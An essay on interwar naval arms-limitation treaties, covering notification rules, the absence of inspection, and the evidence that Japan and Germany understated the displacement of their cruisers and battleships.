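displacement in tons = length × beam × draught × *C* ÷ 35

where the dimensions are in feet and *C* is the share of that rectangular box that the hull fills. A cruiser 590 feet long and 60 feet wide that draws 20 feet and fills 49 percent of its box weighs about 9,900 tons. Each extra foot of draught adds roughly 700 tons. Observers could estimate length and beam from photographs, so a government that wanted to hide weight would understate the draught. Nobody could easily contradict it, because the declared draught left out the weight of fuel.

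Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) suggests that false draughts could hide perhaps 30 percent extra weight before the cheating became obvious. In the example above, that would mean understating the draught by more than four feet. That seems too much to hide from attachés who could watch the ship in harbour, but one or two feet would probably have gone unnoticed.

### The fuller exchange of 1936

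The Second London treaty required much more detailed notice. In the first four months of each year, every party had to send the others its building programme, with the number of ships in each class and their largest guns. It could not lay down a ship it had never announced. At least four months before laying a keel, it had to send fifteen particulars of the ship, including its displacement, dimensions, engine power, speed and armament. If it then changed anything important, the four months started again. Every January it also had to report important alterations to ships it already had.

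Four months' notice was short compared with the three years it took to build a battleship, but it removed most of the advantage of surprise. If one party announced a battleship in January and laid the keel in May, a rival that took two months to decide could announce its own in March and start in July, only two months behind. The arrangement worked less well if the first party waited until the end of April to announce its programme. A rival that had already announced its own would apparently have to wait until the next January to add a ship, and would start about eight months behind.

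The fifteen particulars did not include armour thickness. Armour was one of the heaviest parts of a battleship, so without this figure a treaty partner could not add up the weights of the components and compare the total with the declared displacement. Engine power offered a partial check. By a naval architects' rule of thumb, the engine power needed for a given speed is proportional to displacement raised to the exponent two-thirds, so a ship 20 percent overweight needs about 13 percent more power. A designer could easily explain away a difference of that size, and a dishonest government could falsify the engine power too.

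Still, governments wanted the information enough to bargain for it. The historians Burns and Urquidi, in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), find that the British Admiralty sought the 1935 agreement with Germany partly to get reliable facts about German construction. Greece and Turkey in 1930, and Turkey and the Soviet Union in 1931, had fleets and coastlines too different to set a ratio, so each government promised only to give six months' notice before ordering or laying down a warship.

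Exchanges like these had gaps, and they lasted only as long as both governments wanted them to. Under its 1937 agreement with Britain, the Soviet Union did not have to report ships that it built and used in the Far East, according to the United Press Association's *Naval Treaties*. Germany cancelled its exchange with Britain in April 1939, when Britain had most reason to want official German figures. In a memorandum that WW2DB reproduces, Germany argued that the duty to share information assumed "a relationship of open confidence".

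### Why there were no inspectors

None of the naval treaties set up a body to check compliance. Burns and Urquidi studied the negotiations and found no sign that anyone had considered one. A delegate may have raised the idea in an unrecorded conversation, but it clearly never became a serious proposal. Inspection was a familiar idea. Allied officers were inspecting Germany's disarmament while the Washington conference met, and the League of Nations often discussed supervision in its debates on general disarmament.

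If nobody debated inspection, nobody recorded reasons for rejecting it, so any explanation is partly guesswork. One likely reason is that navies trusted their attachés. Burns and Urquidi found that these officers rarely complained of having too little information to judge compliance. Japan's Pacific islands were the exception. American observers could not visit them, and American officers who had once scorned inspection gradually came to want it there. But the general lack of complaints is weaker evidence than it seems, because a navy that believed a false figure would have had no reason to complain.

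Secrecy was probably another reason. To establish a ship's true weight, an inspector would have needed to see its drawings, or to go aboard and examine its armour and underwater protection. Navies guarded those details closely. The 1936 treaty, whose text is also on NavWeaps, supports this explanation. It left armour out of the exchange and required the parties to keep the information they received confidential until the country that had supplied it chose to publish it.

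National honour mattered too. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, the United States and Britain had rejected international controls and wanted each nation to be responsible for its own compliance. France and its eastern European allies favoured supervision, but France had much less influence in the naval talks than at Paris. By 1921, the victors were also imposing inspection on a defeated enemy, which probably made it unappealing to Japan, which was already being asked to accept a smaller fleet.

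The Inter-Allied Control Commissions, set up under the Treaty of Versailles, could examine Germany's land, sea and air forces, but they could not compel Germany to correct anything. When they found a violation, they complained to the German government. If that failed, they passed the complaint to the Conference of Ambassadors, a standing body of Allied diplomats, which took it up with Berlin again. The ambassadors' last resort was to recommend that their governments occupy German border provinces until Germany complied. Britain in particular thought this far too drastic for most of the violations, so the Allies increasingly let them go.

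Burns and Urquidi judge that the inspection commissions and the military attachés measured Germany's evasions with remarkable accuracy, while French intelligence consistently overestimated them. Good inspection might therefore have reduced false alarms between the naval powers, even without a way to punish cheating. But the Allies could overlook what their inspectors found because Germany in the 1920s was too weak for its evasions to threaten them. No naval power was strong enough relative to the others to ignore their cheating in the same way.

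Turkey accepted a milder arrangement in 1923, when the Treaty of Lausanne demilitarised the straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. An international commission confirmed that the fortifications were gone, and after that it could observe and report but not inspect. It referred its disputes with Turkey to the League, which sided with Turkey every time.

### What a government could do about a cheat

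A government that caught a partner cheating had few remedies short of leaving the treaty. The Washington treaty allowed any party to call a conference if it judged that a "change of circumstances" had materially affected its security. But amendments required mutual agreement, so the cheating party could have vetoed them. The later treaties let a government act alone, but mostly in response to countries outside the agreement.

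| Treaty | What allowed a government to act | What it could do | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Any change that, in its opinion, affected its security | Call a conference | None fixed |
| London, 1930 | New building by a power outside Part III | Raise its own tonnage in that class; its partners could then do so in proportion | None after notice |
| London, 1936: oversized ships | An outside power authorising, building or acquiring one | Exceed the limits on size and guns as far as it thought necessary | Three months |
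| London, 1936: cruisers | Cruiser building by any power | Build heavy cruisers again, and light cruisers of up to 10,000 tons | Only the usual notice of a new ship |
| London, 1936: other changes | Any other change affecting its security, except lawful building by a partner | Add to its building programme, but not exceed the limits on each ship | Three months |

The parties used the clause on oversized ships in 1938, against Japan. The clause could not have helped Britain against a secretly overweight French battleship, because France was a party to the treaty. Britain could have called the violation a change of circumstances and, after three months, built an additional battleship within the limits. By the square law, an additional ship would have been a better response than a heavier one. Britain could also have relied on the traditional rule, which Burns and Urquidi describe, that a violation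 by one party releases the others as soon as they detect it. That would have meant giving up the treaty's benefits over a violation of perhaps a few hundred tons.

All these clauses let the worried government judge its own security needs. This made them easy to use, since a government did not have to prove its case before a tribunal. It also meant that the only protection against a false alarm was the consultation period, which the 1930 clause lacked.

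### Stretching the rules in public

The democracies also stretched the rules, though mostly openly. A government that declares a cruiser at 10,000 tons and builds it at 12,000 has broken the treaty. If it openly adopts a reading that its partners reject, it has started a legal dispute. If it builds fifty cruisers when the treaty does not limit their number, it has stayed within the treaty. A rival would have had good reason to respond differently to each, though writers on the period often call all three cheating.

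The United States relied on a disputed reading of the Washington treaty for its aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The treaty let each power convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the Americans could not make these two work at that weight. They therefore also claimed the extra tonnage in a separate clause, which let navies add 3,000 tons to ships they were keeping, to protect them against aircraft and submarines. According to Naval Gazing, American lists gave the ships as 33,000 tons with an asterisk, although they displaced 36,000. The claim stretched the clause, which was about rebuilding "existing tonnage", because neither carrier was finished. It also saved 6,000 tons of the American carrier allowance for other ships. But other governments could see the asterisk and were free to object or to claim the same extra tonnage.

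Some warships had compartments along the hull below the waterline that the crew could fill with water to absorb the blast of a torpedo. Naval Gazing calls it a "decent dodge" to keep these dry most of the time so that the water did not count towards the ship's weight. The post does not name a navy, but the usual example is the British battleships *Nelson* and *Rodney*. The definition of standard displacement seems to rule this out, since it excluded only fuel and reserve boiler water. The 1930 treaty expressly excluded "ballast water of any kind" for submarines but not for surface ships, which suggests that negotiators knew how to leave water out when they wanted to. However, the definition listed stores and equipment as part of the weight, and seawater pumped in before a battle is arguably neither.

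### The quarrel over gun elevation

The longest dispute was over whether navies could modify battleships to point their guns higher. Thirteen American capital ships could shoot only about 20,000 yards, because their designers had not expected aircraft to report where distant shells fell. Raising the guns' maximum elevation would let them shoot further. The Washington treaty allowed navies to rebuild old capital ships only for defence against air and submarine attack, and it prohibited changes to the "general type of mounting" of the main guns. Raising the elevation had nothing to do with defence against aircraft or submarines, which supported reading the treaty as a ban. But a mounting that lets the guns point higher is arguably still the same general type, and the treaty did not mention elevation.

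The trouble began in December 1922, when Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes, relying on information he had been given, wrongly said in a speech that Britain had increased the elevation of guns on a considerable number of its ships. Britain formally denied it the following March, and Hughes issued a correction. The US government dropped a request for money to alter its own ships once it was clear that the British had not altered theirs, but by December 1923 it was asking again, as New Zealand Times' *United States Navy* (1923) reports.

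The British government's position hardened slowly. In May 1923 a member of Parliament said that both the United States and Japan had voted large sums for elevating guns, and the government replied that it did not plan to protest (Hansard (1923)). By July 1924 ministers had told the United States that such changes would break the treaty, and were telling Japan the same (Hansard (1924)). American officials disagreed among themselves. According to *Naval Armaments*, a contemporary press report, the Navy Department insisted on altering all thirteen ships. The State Department thought this legal, but Hughes worried that other countries would follow.

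In a letter to Congress in January 1925, summarised in the Press Association's *Divergent Opinion*, Hughes wrote that elevating the guns was lawful but might encourage competition. Britain considered it a violation and Japan did not. Naval Gazing says instead that the Americans at first read the treaty as a ban and the British disagreed, but these records from the time are better evidence. The navy secretary, Curtis Wilbur, told Congress that he could not recommend the work because of the government's economy drive, so the changes were held up by the budget, rather than by any agreed reading of the treaty, until Congress paid for them in 1926.

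Judging by the Naval War College's figures, the longer range of British guns mattered more than any plausible amount of hidden weight would have. The United States and Britain argued about gun elevation for years, but neither left the treaty, probably because neither seriously expected to fight the other.

The original rumour lasted even longer, and in January 1928 the American government again had to deny that Britain had raised its guns after the conference. Wairarapa Daily Times' *British Navy* (1928) reports that the story had come back several times and had harmed relations between the two countries. A few American officers could probably have settled the matter by visiting a British dockyard for an afternoon.

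### Competition the treaties allowed

Much of the naval rivalry of the 1920s was in ships whose numbers the Washington treaty did not limit. Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted it to have, and the argument became so heated that the delegates gave up on limiting the number. They limited only the size of each cruiser and its guns, based on Britain's *Hawkins* class. France led the opposition to a British proposal to ban submarines, and the number of submarines also stayed unlimited.

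The London treaty of 1930 closed much of this gap. Burns and Urquidi estimate that it brought more than 70 percent of British, American and Japanese warships under control. But its limits on smaller ships did not bind France, Italy or Germany. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation* (Hall 1982) concludes that the system's breakdown showed how vulnerable limits are when they are "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive". Inspectors would not have fixed that weakness, because building ships the treaties did not restrict was not a violation.

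## What Japanese ship records show

Japan built twelve large cruisers under the treaties, four each in the *Myoko*, *Takao* and *Mogami* classes. All twelve were heavier than Japan declared. Estimates of the excess vary widely, partly because writers often compare a ship's weight measured on one basis with a limit set on another.

### Standard weight and trial weight

The Japanese navy tested new ships at what it called trial displacement, with about two thirds of their fuel and other supplies aboard. The treaties limited standard displacement, which left out fuel. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, lists the *Myoko* design at 10,000 long tons (10,160 metric tons) standard and 11,850 metric tons on trial. The difference is about 1,690 metric tons. Two thirds of the ship's oil would weigh about 1,650 metric tons, so nearly all of the difference was fuel.

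The *Nachi*, the first of the class to be ready, exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by between 10 and 15 percent. It weighed 13,338 metric tons on trial, or about 13,130 long tons, which is 31 percent over the limit but includes fuel. Subtracting 1,690 metric tons for fuel leaves about 11,460 long tons. The blog's own estimate is 11,250, and the warship encyclopedia Navypedia gives 10,980 in its entry *NACHI heavy cruisers*.

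The same check shows which published figures to distrust. The web page *Takao class heavy cruisers* lists 9,850 tons standard and 12,781 on trial, a gap of more than 2,900 tons, although two thirds of the ship's fuel weighed only about 1,700 tons. The 9,850-ton figure is probably the official one. Navypedia's *TAKAO heavy cruisers (1932)* puts the standard weight at 11,350 tons. Navypedia's *MOGAMI light / heavy cruisers* lists the first two *Mogami* ships at 8,500 tons standard and 13,758 fully loaded, a gap of 5,258 tons, yet they carried at most 2,300 tons of oil. The gap for the two later ships was about 2,700 tons, and a similar gap would put the first two at roughly 11,100 tons standard.

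| Class | Declared | Designed | Completed | After rebuilding, 1938–41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Myoko* (1928–29) | 10,000 | 10,000, then about 10,500 | 10,980 to 11,460 | 12,070 to 12,340 |
| *Takao* (1932) | 10,000 or slightly less | 10,000 | 11,350 | 12,570 (two ships) |
| *Mogami* (first two, 1935) | 8,500 | 9,500 | about 11,100 | 12,400 |

All the figures in the table are standard displacement. Those in the last column broke no treaty, because Japan's limits had lapsed at the end of 1936. Counting them as violations would mix lawful peacetime refits with the earlier cheating. American intelligence officers also had unclear tonnage figures during the war. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (October 1942) listed the ship at 8,500 tons "official" and 14,000 "estimated", without specifying which kind of displacement the estimate was.

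According to Navypedia's figures, the eight heavy cruisers of the *Myoko* and *Takao* classes were overweight by a total of about 9,300 tons, nearly the weight of another heavy cruiser. The excess raised Japan's heavy cruiser tonnage from 60 percent of the American allowance to about 65 percent, halfway to the 70 percent its navy had wanted.

### The *Mogami* refit

The four *Takao* ships used up the last of Japan's heavy cruiser allowance under the London treaty of 1930, but Japan could still build light cruisers. It arrived at the declared weight of the *Mogami* by dividing up its light cruiser quota. According to Navypedia, Japan had room for 50,955 tons of new light cruisers by the end of 1936, which the naval staff divided into four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, for a total of 50,900 tons, 55 short of the maximum.

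The staff then set more demanding requirements than it had for the 10,000-ton cruisers. It wanted fifteen 6.1-inch guns, twelve torpedo tubes, a speed of 37 knots, and enough armour around the magazines to stop 8-inch shells. The designers started from plans for an improved *Takao*, which the London treaty had prevented Japan from building. They used welding to lighten the hull, but their 1931 design still came to 9,500 tons.

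A light cruiser could lawfully weigh up to 10,000 tons, so at 9,500 tons the false declaration would have broken only the cap on total tonnage. The quota had room for five ships of that weight instead of six, and for only four at the about 11,100 tons that the first two actually weighed. Each of those two also exceeded the weight limit for any cruiser, which legally made it a capital ship.

The staff also required a design in which twin 8-inch turrets could quickly replace the triple 6.1-inch ones. This prepared Japan for breakout, a rapid move past treaty limits using capacity built up in advance. It arguably did not violate the treaty, which classed a cruiser by the guns it currently carried. Between January 1939 and April 1940 the dockyards fitted all four ships with ten 8-inch guns each. Refitting the whole class took about fifteen months, whereas building the *Mogami* had taken nearly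 four years.

The navy built the last two ships in the plan to a different design, the *Tone* class, which NavWeaps lists as carrying the same 8-inch gun from completion. All six planned light cruisers so became heavy cruisers, and Japan went to war with eighteen heavy cruisers. The 1930 treaty had allowed Japan twelve and the United States eighteen. Converting lawful hulls after the limits lapsed therefore changed the balance in heavy cruisers more than all the hidden tonnage in the *Myoko* and *Takao* classes, although the six ships would have been useful even with lighter guns.

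### Deceit and poor weight control

The *Myoko* class was overweight partly by choice. Its first designer, Hiraga Yuzuru, persuaded the Naval General Staff to leave out torpedoes, which he thought as dangerous to the ship as to the enemy. After Fujimoto Kikuo replaced him, the navy's torpedo specialists persuaded the staff to put them back, and the staff added two more anti-aircraft guns. Weapons and Warfare reports that the staff expected its changes to add 500 metric tons to a design already at the treaty limit. Asada shows that the staff also led the navy's opposition to the treaties.

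But the *Nachi* came out almost 1,000 metric tons heavier than even the revised plan. So about a third of its excess weight was deliberate, and the rest came from bad estimating or poor control in the shipyard. It is hard to believe that anyone wanted this unplanned weight. By the earlier rule of roughly 700 tons to the foot, it left the hull nearly a foot and a half deeper in the water, with more of the side armour below the surface. (The blog says almost four feet, which seems too much for that weight.) The ships also lost about an eighth of their range. The navy ran their speed trials at the weight they should have had, and two of the four still fell short of the planned 35.5 knots.

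A navy could misjudge a ship's weight without planning to cheat. The first American treaty cruisers, the *Pensacola* class, weighed about 9,100 tons, 9 percent below the 10,000-ton limit. However, all three Japanese classes came out too heavy, and Japan did not correct the figures it gave other governments. From 1930 it also had to report each new cruiser's weight on completion, so a design error could explain the extra weight of the *Takao* and *Mogami* classes but not the false reports.

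The dates also weaken the excuse of ignorance. Shipyards had begun three of the four *Takao* ships before the navy accepted the *Nachi* on 26 November 1928, so the staff might not yet have known how heavy the earlier class would be. But the shipyard laid the keel of the fourth, the *Maya*, eight days after that acceptance. The *Mogami*'s 1931 design already differed from the declared figure by 1,000 tons, so that part of the discrepancy can only have been deceit.

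Hiraga's papers might settle more of this. The University of Tokyo holds about 40,000 of them, including weight calculations for earlier cruisers and files on the *Nachi* and *Myoko*. The title of one item in the Yuzuru Hiraga Digital Archive, *13500Tons 33Knots 10000Tons 35.5Knots*, gives the *Myoko*'s specification next to that of a slower ship 3,500 tons heavier. A related paper from January 1922, the month before the Washington treaty was signed, also mentions 13,500 tons. Japanese designers apparently had a good idea of what a less cramped cruiser would weigh.

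### What crowded hulls cost

When a ship leans, the water pushes up harder on the lower side and rolls it back upright. Weight placed high up works against this. Japanese designers were putting more guns, torpedo tubes and tall bridges on hulls that they had made as light as possible. In March 1934 the torpedo boat *Tomozuru* capsized in rough weather within weeks of entering service, killing about a hundred men. Japan had designed this type of boat to stay under 600 tons because the London treaty set no limits on warships that small.

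The accident led the navy to check its other designs. It lowered the superstructure of all four *Mogami* cruisers and removed the planned aircraft hangar. On the two still on the slipway, it also reduced the height between decks and cut the number of boilers from ten to eight.

Hull strength was a separate problem. A hull behaves like a long beam, and when wave crests lift both ends at once, the middle sags, squeezing the deck. On 26 September 1935 a fleet on manoeuvres sailed into a typhoon about 250 miles east of northern Japan. The seas broke the bows off two destroyers, the *Hatsuyuki* and the *Yugiri*, and damaged many other ships, including two aircraft carriers. According to Kobayashi's engineering case study, *The 4th Fleet incident*, investigators found that the deck plates wrinkled as the destroyers pitched, and the wrinkles became cracks that finally cut through the ship.

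In July an officer had examined similar wrinkles on another destroyer, the *Murakumo*, and warned that the whole type was seriously weak and that its part in the manoeuvres needed rethinking. His superior rejected the report because he feared embarrassment just before the exercise, and the navy strengthened only the *Murakumo*.

Kobayashi partly blames the treaties for making designers fit their weapons into a limited weight. This explains the *Mogami* well, but the two destroyers less well. Their type had been in service for seven years, so the navy had designed it before a treaty first capped Japan's destroyer tonnage in 1930. The pressure on their designers was indirect: because Japan had accepted a smaller battle fleet, the navy wanted every small ship to carry as much as possible. Later calculations also suggest that the methods of the time underestimated how much strain a long, flared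 bow adds when it plunges into a wave. An honest designer with weight to spare might have made the same mistake, though probably with a larger margin of safety.

The *Mogami*'s hull had already deformed before the storm, during trials in only a slight sea. The typhoon then damaged it and the *Mikuma* so badly that the navy stopped work on the other two ships. By the summer of 1936 the navy had a new design, which replaced welds with rivets in the most heavily loaded joints, strengthened the hull lengthwise and added bulges along the sides. The bulges widened the hull at the waterline from 18.0 to 19.2 metres. A hull's resistance to rolling over grows roughly with the cube of its width, so the bulges increased that resistance by about a fifth.

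The *Mogami* cruisers were ordered at 8,500 tons and 37 knots. The repaired design made 35 knots and weighed 11,200 tons, which was a fair estimate of what the ship had to weigh all along. Much of the weight added after 1935 kept the ship afloat and intact but did not make it fight better, so a rival who counted every extra ton as extra strength would have overrated it. Cheating also kept ships out of service. No *Mogami* cruiser was ready again until October 1937, and the *Mogami* itself was in the dockyard until February 1938. Workers stripped most of the fleet's smaller ships almost to their frames, and did not finish strengthening the last ships in the fleet until the end of 1938.

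Tokyo kept the cause secret, but the deaths were reported abroad. Two days after the storm, the Wanganui Chronicle's *Disaster at Sea* (1935) reported in New Zealand that one sailor had died and 52 had been swept overboard, close to the 54 deaths given in Fandom's *4th Fleet (Imperial Japanese Navy)*. The newspaper attributed the disaster to a collision. A foreign naval architect who knew that the bows of two destroyers had snapped off would have learned a good deal about how Japan was saving weight.

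### Tenders and liners that could become carriers

Japan also prepared to exceed its Washington limit of 81,000 tons of aircraft carriers. The 1930 treaty exempted auxiliary ships that met certain conditions, including a design speed of no more than 20 knots, no armour and no means of landing aircraft. The exempt ships included tenders, which carry fuel, spare parts and workshops for submarines or seaplanes. In 1933 the navy began building the submarine tender *Taigei*, and in the next two years it began two more, the *Tsurugisaki* and the *Takasaki*. It planned all three so that a dockyard could later add a hangar and a flight deck.

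Between 1940 and 1942 the tenders became the light carriers *Ryuho*, *Shoho* and *Zuiho*. Each conversion took about a year, while a new carrier such as the *Soryu* took three years to build. Each converted tender could operate about thirty aircraft, fewer than half as many as a large carrier, and mechanical trouble reduced their value further. Still, conversion meant that other navies would get about two years less warning. Before the conversion, an attaché might have guessed the hull's purpose, but he could not have shown that Japan had built a carrier.

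Japan's other reserve of potential carriers was its passenger liners. In 1939 a Japanese shipping company began building two large liners, and the navy paid more than half the cost in return for features that would make them easier to convert later. They entered service in 1942 as the carriers *Junyo* and *Hiyo*, each with about fifty aircraft. *H-008-3*, a US Navy history bulletin (Cox, 2017), describes an attack in April 1943 in which an American submarine fired ten torpedoes at these two carriers and a third converted liner, the *Taiyo*. The torpedoes did only light damage because they were faulty.

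Preparing liners for war was lawful, unlike the cruisers' excess weight, because the Washington treaty's restrictions on preparing merchant ships had lapsed more than two years before work began on the *Junyo*. The US Naval Technical Mission to Japan, which examined the Japanese navy's ships, weapons and records from September 1945, still devoted one of its 185 reports to provisions for converting merchant ships.

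### The oxygen torpedo

No treaty limited the quality of torpedoes, and Japan gained more from better torpedoes than from any extra plating. As Cox explains, the Japanese navy relied above all on night torpedo attacks to wear down the approaching American fleet. It trained hard at night, picked lookouts for their night vision, and spent years developing a torpedo that would outrange anything an enemy could fire back.

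An ordinary torpedo of the time burned fuel in compressed air. Nearly four fifths of air is nitrogen, which does not help the fuel burn, takes up room and leaves a trail of bubbles. Pure oxygen avoids these problems, but it tends to explode when it meets oil. Milford's *Imperial Japanese Navy Torpedoes Part II* describes how Japan began trying oxygen-enriched air in 1916 but gave up after explosions. A group of Japanese officers then went to England to study torpedo making at a Weymouth factory. They concluded that the new British battleships *Nelson* and *Rodney* carried torpedoes that used oxygen or enriched air, and reported this in the summer of 1928. Japan resumed its work before the end of the year.

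The engineers solved the worst problem by starting the engine on ordinary air and switching to oxygen once it was running. They tested the torpedo successfully in 1933, and the navy adopted it in 1935 as the Type 93, which Americans later called the Long Lance.

| Japanese 24-inch torpedo | Burned fuel in | Speed | Range at that speed | Explosive charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 90 | Compressed air | 46 knots | 7,000 metres | 400 kg |
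| Type 93 | Pure oxygen | 49 knots | 20,000 metres | 490 kg |

By Milford's figures, 299 kilograms of oxygen could replace 1,495 kilograms of air. Removing more than a tonne of nitrogen let a torpedo of the same diameter travel almost three times as far, slightly faster and with a bigger explosive charge. American torpedo crews usually attacked from within five nautical miles, or about 9,000 metres, so a Japanese cruiser could fire from well beyond that distance.

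The first ships to receive the Type 93, in 1938, were the four *Myoko* cruisers. Torpedo tubes accounted for part of the weight that had put that class over the limit in the 1920s, so the illegal tonnage helped carry a legal weapon. But a cruiser within the 10,000-ton limit could also have carried the new torpedo, and an inspector checking displacement and gun calibre would have had no reason to object to it. The crews guarded the secret, calling the oxygen bottle a "secondary air tank", and when an informant described the weapon to the American attaché in 1940, experts in Washington refused to believe him. Milford credits Japanese torpedoes fired from surface ships, sometimes with the help of gunfire, with sinking sixteen American warships during the war. The torpedoes also had faults, and some exploded long before they reached a target.

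### The *Yamato* and the end of the limits

When dockyards rearmed the *Mogami* cruisers, some of the old triple turrets became secondary armament on the *Yamato* and *Musashi*, the largest battleships ever built. The US Naval Technical Mission to Japan reported that each displaced 63,000 tons standard and 73,000 tons fully loaded, and carried nine 18.1-inch guns with a range of 45,000 yards. The standard figure was 80 percent above the old Washington limit of 35,000 tons.

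Japan was breaking no treaty that bound it when workers at Kure laid the keel of the *Yamato* on 4 November 1937. Its treaty limits had expired at the end of 1936, and it had not signed the new treaty concluded that year. Design work had started in 1934, while Japan was still bound, but the treaties restricted building and acquiring ships, not designing them.

The secrecy was lawful too, because Japan's duty to report new ships had ended along with the limits. The navy asked parliament for money for two 35,000-ton battleships and hid part of the extra cost in requests for smaller ships it did not intend to build. It described the 18.1-inch guns as 40-centimetre guns, or about 16-inch, and the Nagasaki shipyard hid the *Musashi* behind a huge rope screen. After Japan declined in 1938 to tell the other powers what it was building, they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons, still 18,000 tons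 less than the *Yamato*. Ship for ship, the other powers were further behind after Japan's lawful withdrawal and silence than any of the cruiser violations had left them.

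## What German and Italian ship records show

Historians have to work out the true weights of Japan's cruisers from trial results and the size of their oil tanks, but the German navy recorded its ships' true weights itself. A memorandum written on 18 February 1938 by an office of the naval high command in Berlin lists the actual weights of Germany's new battleships next to the figures the navy had given the British. Allied prosecutors later used it as document C-23 at Nuremberg, where an international tribunal tried Germany's surviving leaders in 1945 and 1946. An English translation of extracts appears in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938).

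| Ships | Actual tons | Notified tons | Excess | Actual draught | Notified draught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* | 31,300 | 26,000 | 20% | 8.55 m | 7.50 m |
| *Bismarck*, *Tirpitz* | 41,700 | 35,000 | 19% | 8.69 m | 7.90 m |
| Planned "H" class, first option | 56,200 | 46,850 | 20% | 9.60 m | 8.40 m |
| Second option | 56,200 | 45,000 | 25% | 9.60 m | 8.15 m |
| Third option | 56,200 | 43,000 | 31% | 9.60 m | 7.85 m |

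### False draughts and planned lies

Germany was honest about the dimensions that a photograph would reveal, but it understated draught. In November 1935 Erwin Wassner, its naval attaché in London, gave the Admiralty the correct length and beam of the *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*, according to Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025), which cites his file in the German archives. He gave the draught as 7.5 metres, and by 1938 the navy knew it was more than a metre deeper. For the *Bismarck* the difference was about two and a half feet.

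The false draught and weight that Germany declared for the *Bismarck* did not quite match. NavWeaps lists the ship's draught at several weights, and each extra metre of draught corresponds to about 5,900 tons. At the declared draught of 7.90 metres, the ship would therefore have weighed about 37,000 tons, 2,000 more than declared. A foreign naval architect would have needed the exact shape of the hull to spot this, and Germany did not hand that over.

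Before construction of the H class began, the navy had one true weight for the ships and three possible false ones, each with a matching false draught. An office called A IV advised against declaring a larger tonnage than Britain, the Soviet Union or Japan was likely to announce soon, so that Germany would not be "held responsible for a race in armaments". The limit was still 35,000 tons in February 1938, but the other powers were preparing to raise it because of Japan's silence. A IV wanted Germany to wait to see how far they raised it.

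The German navy had already decided how large a ship it wanted to build, and would choose the declared size based on what other governments announced. The smaller the ships they announced, the more Germany would understate the size of its own. The third option would have hidden 13,200 tons and nearly six feet of draught, which seems too much for an attaché who could see the anchorage to miss.

### Raeder's explanation

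Erich Raeder, who had commanded the navy from 1928 to 1943, had to answer for the memorandum in May 1946. He did not dispute that Germany had violated the 1937 agreement with Britain. According to the official trial record, available at Project Gutenberg, he said that nobody had set out to make the ships 20 percent heavier. He said the navy kept adding internal walls because Germany would have very few battleships and wanted them to be as hard to sink as possible. He added that German designers had not built such ships for many years and needed repeated corrections, and that the navy had reported the original design figures but not the growth.

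Wilhelm Süchting, a former director of the Hamburg shipyard Blohm & Voss, supported him in a sworn statement. He described hulls with many bulkheads only about ten metres apart, and armour plates heavier and larger than those other navies used. But on the central point, Süchting wrote only that he assumed the declared weights were the original design weights.

This account may be true for the *Scharnhorst*. Raeder testified that in 1934 the navy expected a ship with three main turrets to weigh 25,000 or 26,000 tons, and the prosecution produced no evidence that the navy knew this was wrong when Wassner reported 26,000 tons in November 1935. According to MaritimeQuest's *Scharnhorst*, the keel was laid on 15 June 1935, so the ship was then only five months into construction. The reported figure could have been honest at the time and become false as work continued.

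The Germans knew the *Bismarck* would exceed the 35,000-ton limit, according to the history on NavWeaps. When they found that the final design was far too heavy, they considered using smaller guns, putting the same guns into fewer turrets, combining two sets of secondary guns into one, or thinning the armour. The naval authorities rejected all of these options, decided to build a ship of about 42,000 tons, and chose to deceive the British and Americans about it. They also expected Japan's refusal of the new treaty to raise the limit to 45,000 tons in 1937, so they may have thought the lie would soon be unnecessary.

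The H class is even harder to reconcile with Raeder's account, because its original design weight was 56,200 tons, before construction could have added any weight.

David Maxwell-Fyfe, the British prosecutor, asked Raeder why Germany had not sent Britain the corrected figures in the fourteen months before it ended the 1935 agreement. Raeder answered, "I cannot tell you that today." Maxwell-Fyfe then read him A IV's advice about the blame for an arms race and suggested that this was the reason. Raeder replied that the advice concerned a future date. He was probably right about that, since A IV was discussing tonnages still to be announced. The same thinking may well have kept the older figures in place, but the memorandum does not state this.

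### Was the extra weight only defensive?

Raeder also insisted that the navy had never used the extra tonnage to increase the ships' offensive power. *Bismarck Weights*, on the Battleship Bismarck Website, partly supports this claim. Armour made up about 19,100 of the Bismarck's 43,978 metric tons, or 43 percent, while the guns and their equipment, excluding turret armour, made up 11 percent. But a ship that is harder to sink can also keep firing for longer. By the US Naval War College's measure of fighting strength, 20 percent more staying power was worth as much as 20 percent more firepower.

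The *Bismarck*'s final weight gives some support to his complaint about inexperienced designers. The finished ship came to about 43,280 long tons, 1,580 more than in the memorandum. About 650 tons of the difference is drinking and washing water, which the treaty definition included and the German "type displacement" left out. The other 930 tons look like real growth after February 1938. Raeder said the navy disliked the added draught because German river mouths are shallow, and there is no reason to doubt him. Many accounts, including Royal Museums Greenwich's *Bismarck (1939)*, still give the memorandum's figure of 41,700 tons.

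The *Bismarck*'s excess tonnage, like that of Japan's *Nachi*, was partly deliberate and partly accidental, but the proportions were very different. The German navy had accepted roughly 7,000 tons of excess before accident added less than a thousand more.

### The total that Germany kept to

Raeder's best argument was about total tonnage. The 35 percent rule allowed Germany 183,750 tons of capital ships. Excerpts in the Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* show that his lawyer, Walter Siemers, counted Germany's three existing armoured ships at 30,000 tons, then corrected this to about 34,000. He put the four new battleships at 146,000 tons, which is exactly the sum of two ships of 31,300 tons and two of 41,700, so the defence was using the true weights. All seven ships came to 180,000 tons, just inside the limit. They would still have fitted,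 with about 600 tons to spare, if the *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* had each weighed 43,280 tons.

Germany therefore kept within its limit on total tonnage while lying about the weights of individual ships. The declared weights of the same seven ships add up to only 152,000 tons. A British official who trusted them would have expected the German battle fleet to reach 29 percent of Britain's 525,000 tons, when it was on course to reach 34 percent.

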